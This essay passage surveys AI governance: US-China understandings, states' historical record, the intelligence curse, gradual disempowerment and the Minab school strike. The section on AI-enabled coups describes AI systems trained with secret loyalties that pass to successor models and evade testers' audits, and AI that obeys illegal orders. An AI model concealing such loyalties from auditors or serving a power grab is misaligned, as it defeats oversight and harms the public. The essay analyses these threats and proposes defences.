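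Any promise about human involvement would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in a few seconds is formally involved, and a software update could remove that step without any outward sign. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding could still be useful if the two armed forces wrote it into their orders, because officers would then have a rule to cite when someone told them to hand a decision to a machine.

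In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Stan quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". These statements make an international inspectorate very unlikely while Trump is president, though they don't rule out an agreement between the two countries alone. Xi also committed China to little, since he offered no limit on Chinese models and no access for inspectors.

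| Result | Who has stated it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Both governments, in writing | A political promise to meet, with no penalty for stopping |
| Incident channel, September | Both governments, in writing | A political promise to set up contact, with "incident" undefined |
| Minimum guardrails, November | Trump, in an interview | Nothing specific |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent, in an interview | Nothing enforceable, and the scope is unclear |
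| Opposition to global rules, November | Trump, at the meeting | Nothing binding, but it is current American policy |

None of these results is a treaty, and none limits how either country trains, releases or uses a model. The two governments also kept competing. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent insisted afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead.

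Rival states can talk while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 while they were building thousands of missiles, and it helped them avoid a war that neither wanted. It didn't slow the arms race, and neither will a channel for AI incidents. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an AI incident, with a named office on each side that must answer within an hour, would be a modest result but more useful than another promise of guardrails.

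## Whether control by states would be good for people

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war and still leave each government free to use AI against its own people. To prevent that, Aschenbrenner relies on constitutions, courts, and officers who refuse illegal orders. Those restraints have held in some countries and failed in others, so it matters why they hold and whether they would still hold with advanced AI.

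### What states have done with power

Strong states have made daily life much safer. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that late medieval Europe had more than 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people, whereas western Europe now has about one. Courts and police account for part of the decline, because they gave people an alternative to private revenge. Better medicine also contributed by saving many people who would once have died of their wounds. Estimates for societies without a state are more contested. The psychologist Steven Pinker put violent deaths at about 15% of all deaths at the prehistoric sites he surveyed, but the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson replied that those sites were unusually violent.

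States also provide public goods that markets tend to neglect. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before governments, working through the World Health Organization, ended its natural spread in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied vaccine despite the Cold War.

Elections seem to make governments more careful with lives. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, although scholars dispute a few cases. In China's famine of 1959 to 1961, officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, no newspaper could contradict them, and an estimated 15 to 55 million people died. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that free societies have generally done better on prosperity, innovation, social progress, resilience and human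 development. Some of the causation may run the other way, since wealth helps democracy survive. China has also lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty without free elections.

Governments have killed more people than any private group has. The Second World War killed roughly 60 to 80 million people. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. He later raised his total for the century to about 262 million, partly because he began counting Mao's famine as murder.

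Many historians think parts of Rummel's count are far too high. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, most of them under Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, who had access to archives that opened later, estimates that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million people, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included.

Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Mao's China account for much of the killing in either count, so the lower figures don't change Rummel's main finding that democracies rarely murder their own citizens in large numbers. Democracies have been much less careful with other people's lives. The Bengal famine of 1943 probably killed two to three million people under a British government that answered to voters in Britain but not in Bengal.

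### Why rulers have needed the people they rule

Many of the limits on rulers' power exist because rulers needed help from their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers had to get money and soldiers from their subjects to fight wars, so subjects could demand something in return. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years but had to summon it in 1640, when he needed money to fight the Scots. Parliament used the chance to limit his powers. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War, Britain dropped the property rules that had kept about 40% of men from voting.

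Rulers who need something from their people do not always bargain for it. Russia's tsars, for example, took soldiers and grain from peasants mostly by force. People gain leverage when a ruler needs something they can withhold, such as skilled work, honest tax returns or willing service.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on Tilly's argument and considers what happens when AI, rather than people, meets those needs. It distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting, from the less visible pressure that comes from a state's reliance on human work. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled police and soldiers, who held back, but machines that followed orders might have fired. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

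AI could weaken people's leverage over revenue in the same way. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and a quarter of those people stop working and paying, it loses 20% of its revenue. If AI companies supplied 90% of the revenue and people only 10%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%.

Officials are the third group that rulers depend on. Laws are general, so somebody has to decide how to apply them, and a clerk or judge can soften a cruel rule or refuse to apply it. A government that automated those decisions would apply laws more consistently, and probably have less petty corruption, but it would lose officials who can object.

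### The intelligence curse

Oil-rich countries give some idea of how governments behave when they need their people less. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens. Such states often have poor schools, weak institutions and widespread poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to face the same temptation to neglect people.

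The argument is that AI could remove a government's financial incentive to invest in people. Suppose it costs a government $100,000 to educate a child who will later pay $300,000 in extra taxes. Even a selfish ruler would build the school. If AI does the work that the child would have done, the extra taxes disappear and the government doesn't recover the $100,000. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government no longer has a financial reason to hire them.

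Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and because oil runs out, it has a reason to develop other industries. AI could eventually replace the guards and officials too, and it keeps improving. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if the share of government revenue from company taxes rose towards the share that some countries get from oil. Company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

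But similar resource wealth has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats share wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had fought against an armed rebellion in the south.

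If that explanation is right, an autocrat who can use advanced AI to watch everyone and send drones against rebels has less to fear from a revolt, and may take back what he once conceded. Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse.

Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

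Economists and political scientists still argue about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over more than a century and concluded in 2011 that oil does not generally make them more authoritarian. If they are right, many oil states were badly governed for other reasons, and the parallel between oil and AI is a weaker reason for alarm. Their finding would not affect Tilly's point about soldiers and officials, because oil has never replaced them.

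Drago and Laine draw an older parallel with weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was cheap enough to arm ordinary men, so armies grew and power spread more widely. On this view, AI that works without people could concentrate power again, this time in whoever owns the machines.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies through a series of steps that each make the next one easier, without any AI system rebelling or anyone plotting. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors do. Its former workers have less money to spend and can no longer strike. The company uses some of its profits to lobby for weaker rules, and AI-made news and entertainment make the change seem normal. Governments accept the automation because rival states are automating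 too.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well and still vote, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise ministers and carry out decisions, and hardly anyone could follow what they do. In absolute disempowerment, people couldn't secure food or land because AI-run businesses would outbid them. Carvalho (2025) describes a related tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The nearest precedent, in this account, is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies.

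The best reply is that votes and laws can protect people whom the economy does not need. Rich countries spend about 8% of their GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work and could not fight in a war. Governments that try to cut pensions often lose elections. Pensions are a limited example, because most pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to grow old. No democracy has yet had a majority of adults whose work nobody needed.

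Governments can also share the income from AI. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters later elected a governor who promised larger payments, but legislators have not returned to the old formula. They set the amount each year, so Alaskans have to keep using their votes to defend the dividend.

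Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can move the problem elsewhere. People who have lost their wages to AI would rely on the state for income, which would give the state more leverage over them while their own leverage over it shrank. Shares in their own names, or other property that officials can't easily take away, would reduce this danger more than a monthly payment would.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress may not be smooth if millions of people lose their jobs. They would probably protest while armies and ministries still depended on human staff, and laws passed then could remain in force after that dependence ended. People in a democracy therefore have a chance to protect themselves, but they would have to act before human staff were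 fully replaced.

Competition between states would discourage such protection, because a country that kept people in charge of its factories and armed forces might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes on AI income, limits on what AI may decide alone, and regular measurement of how much influence people still have. They expect the limits to serve mainly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

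### How AI could help someone seize power

Laws protect people only while someone is willing to enforce them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI much more capable than people could remove the check that reluctant soldiers provide. Even without such AI, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

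One way a leader could seize power is by replacing people with AI systems that openly obey that leader. Forethought calls this singular loyalty. During a crisis, an army might hurry to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict, the robots may obey an illegal order. To prevent this, Forethought proposes training government AI to follow the law and dividing command so that no one person controls enough military AI to stage a coup.

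AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of a lab might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including models that the army later buys. The army's tests might miss it if the lab's AI were better at hiding the loyalty than the testers' AI was at finding it. Forethought recommends independent audits with access to the model's internal workings and training data, and security measures that apply to a lab's own executives.

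In the remaining route, a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems, or design and build weapons in secret. They could do this even if the army had no robots. In the past, a private army needed thousands of recruits, any of whom could have revealed the plan. Forethought recommends sharing AI's abilities with legislatures, auditors and other parts of government, so that no small group has much better advice than everyone else.

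Forethought also wants armies to use AI from several developers, which lowers the chance that most of a force is compromised but raises the chance that part of it is. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of supplying systems with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5%. With three suppliers that each equip a third of the force, the chance that at least two thirds is compromised falls to about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one third is compromised rises to about 14%. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Several suppliers are therefore safer only if the loyal part of the force can stop the rest.

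Training AI to refuse unlawful orders raises the question of who decides what is lawful. Elected leaders could lose command of their own forces if a model refused too readily, but a model that accepted any official legal opinion would offer little protection against unlawful orders. Such training is also risky for developers, because under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the Anthropic case, a company that trained a military model to refuse illegal orders could count as a supply chain risk.

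Forethought sees the greatest danger coming from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. If a government took over the labs, the labs' leaders would answer to the head of state. Forethought advises governments to avoid a central project unless other risks make one necessary.

### Too much state or too little

A state too weak to enforce its laws also leaves people unprotected. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. On one side of the corridor is a despotic Leviathan, a state that overpowers its people, and on the other is an absent Leviathan, a state that can't keep order or provide basic services.

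*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces several countries' positions over time. Iran after 1979 and China after 1949 move out on the despotic side, the Democratic Republic of the Congo remains on the absent side, and Britain and the United States end up in the corridor. The language model that produced the scores was probably trained on text about the theory, so the scores are more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it. The Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote.

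AI could push a country towards despotism by making laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable because police officers ignore minor offences. In 2022 an American regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues worry about a government enforcing every rule on people that strictly. They also expect AI to concentrate decisions in a few central systems, which would need fewer officials and give more control to whoever ran them.

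AI could also weaken the state if criminals, companies and other groups learned to use it faster than officials did. It could help them create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for a tax inspector to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for private users might produce more activity than a government could monitor. Even a government with good AI may fail to use it. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model correctly identified sham companies, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on its findings.

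Both dangers can affect the same country, because a state may be strong when dealing with poor people but weak when dealing with rich ones. The US tax authority has audited many low-income workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its automated system. Bullock and colleagues think better AI could take people's circumstances into account and handle the complicated returns of the rich. A more capable state could then be fairer, which is a good argument against keeping advanced AI out of government.

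Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human officials who oversee AI, and new ways for citizens to take part in order to stay in the corridor. One idea is a "digital twin", a model that learns a person's views and represents them in public decisions. A government could use these models to learn what millions of people want. But the models would give people nothing to withhold if the government ignored them, so they are a poor substitute for the leverage Tilly described.

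### Maven and the school at Minab

The American armed forces already use AI to choose targets. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests what to strike. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Planners had probably chosen many of those targets beforehand. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon continued after Google withdrew.

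On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the investigation, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan attributes the strike to AI alone in the headline, which goes further than the findings he describes.

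Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be compatible with the reported findings, because people can trust software too much even when it works as intended, and an old photograph can mislead a human analyst too. Without seeing the full review, outsiders can't tell whether the strike would still have happened if Maven hadn't been used. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said soon after the strike that the attack had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

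Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The Pentagon has been slow to account for the school strike in Iran. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French report on the Bloomberg investigation, says some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nonetheless publicly blamed Iran. An investigation began in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's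 findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

Investigators, legislators and journalists have given the public a partial account, work they could not have done in an autocracy. But American democracy has done almost nothing for the families in Minab. They can't vote in American elections, and the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime.

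### Who can remove, inspect, appeal and leave

The same four tests apply to governments and companies: whether the people affected can remove the decision-makers, see what they do, appeal to someone independent, and leave.

| | Citizens of a democracy | Subjects of an autocracy | Users of an AI company | People abroad whom a state's AI affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove** | Yes, at elections | No, short of a revolt or a split among the rulers | No, unless they hold enough voting shares | No |
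| **See** | Partly, but secrecy covers much military use | Very little | Partly, from what the company publishes or a regulator demands | Little, mostly through journalists and leaks |
| **Appeal** | Yes, though courts often defer on national security | Rarely against the rulers | Yes, in a state's courts and within the limits of the contract | Rarely |
| **Leave** | With difficulty | With difficulty, and in some countries not at all | Easily, while competitors offer something similar | They can stop using the state's AI but can't escape its weapons |

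Democracies do much better than companies at allowing leaders to be removed. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes the structure that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else through a single share held by a company of theirs, so an investor who bought every share on the public market would still lose any vote that the founders opposed.

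The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although amendments could change it. This arrangement may protect the company's safety commitments from investors who want quicker profits. But the public elects neither the founders nor the trustees, so people have to trust their judgement or rely on a government to restrain them.

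Governments may not want to restrain AI companies. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that states often rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. Reis proposes AI workers as a further check, because labs need their scarce skills. As in Tilly's mechanism, the workers' leverage depends on being needed, so a lab's leaders will have less reason to fear a walkout as AI takes over more of the research.

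The main advantage of companies over states is that people can leave them more easily. A hospital that dislikes one model can switch to another within weeks, while a citizen who dislikes a government usually has to give up a home and a job to get away from it. This advantage lasts only as long as there are competitors. It also doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as victims of fraud committed with it.

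If the US government took over the leading labs and merged them, Americans would gain a vote over who runs frontier AI, though only as one issue among many in a presidential election. They would probably know less about the work, because the government would classify it. Decisions would be harder to challenge in court, since judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and users would have no competing lab to switch to. A regulator with the power to inspect private labs would let the public learn more while preserving the choice between labs. If a single company came to dominate anyway, that choice would already be gone, and Americans would be better off with decision-makers they could vote out.

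State control benefits people much less in an autocracy. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who direct a lab, and the lab's private owners can't openly refuse those officials for long. Such a government is limited mainly by its need for people to work, fight and carry out orders, and AI could replace those people. Open-weight models would let some people avoid a censored AI service, but wouldn't help them avoid surveillance cameras in the street.

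People in other countries would have the least protection from a state that controlled advanced AI. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China, so nearly 80% live under governments that control neither country's leading labs. A private lab's foreign customers have contracts with it and bring its owners some revenue. They would have less claim on a lab run by a foreign state, which could treat their access to AI as a favour to grant or withdraw.

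International courts have occasionally heard cases from such people. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had failed to properly investigate the deaths of Iraqi civilians in Basra, where British soldiers were in control. But in 2001 it refused to hear a case over a NATO air strike on Belgrade, because bombing a city did not bring its people within the attackers' jurisdiction. The United States does not belong to the court, and even if it did, the families in Minab would face the same obstacle.
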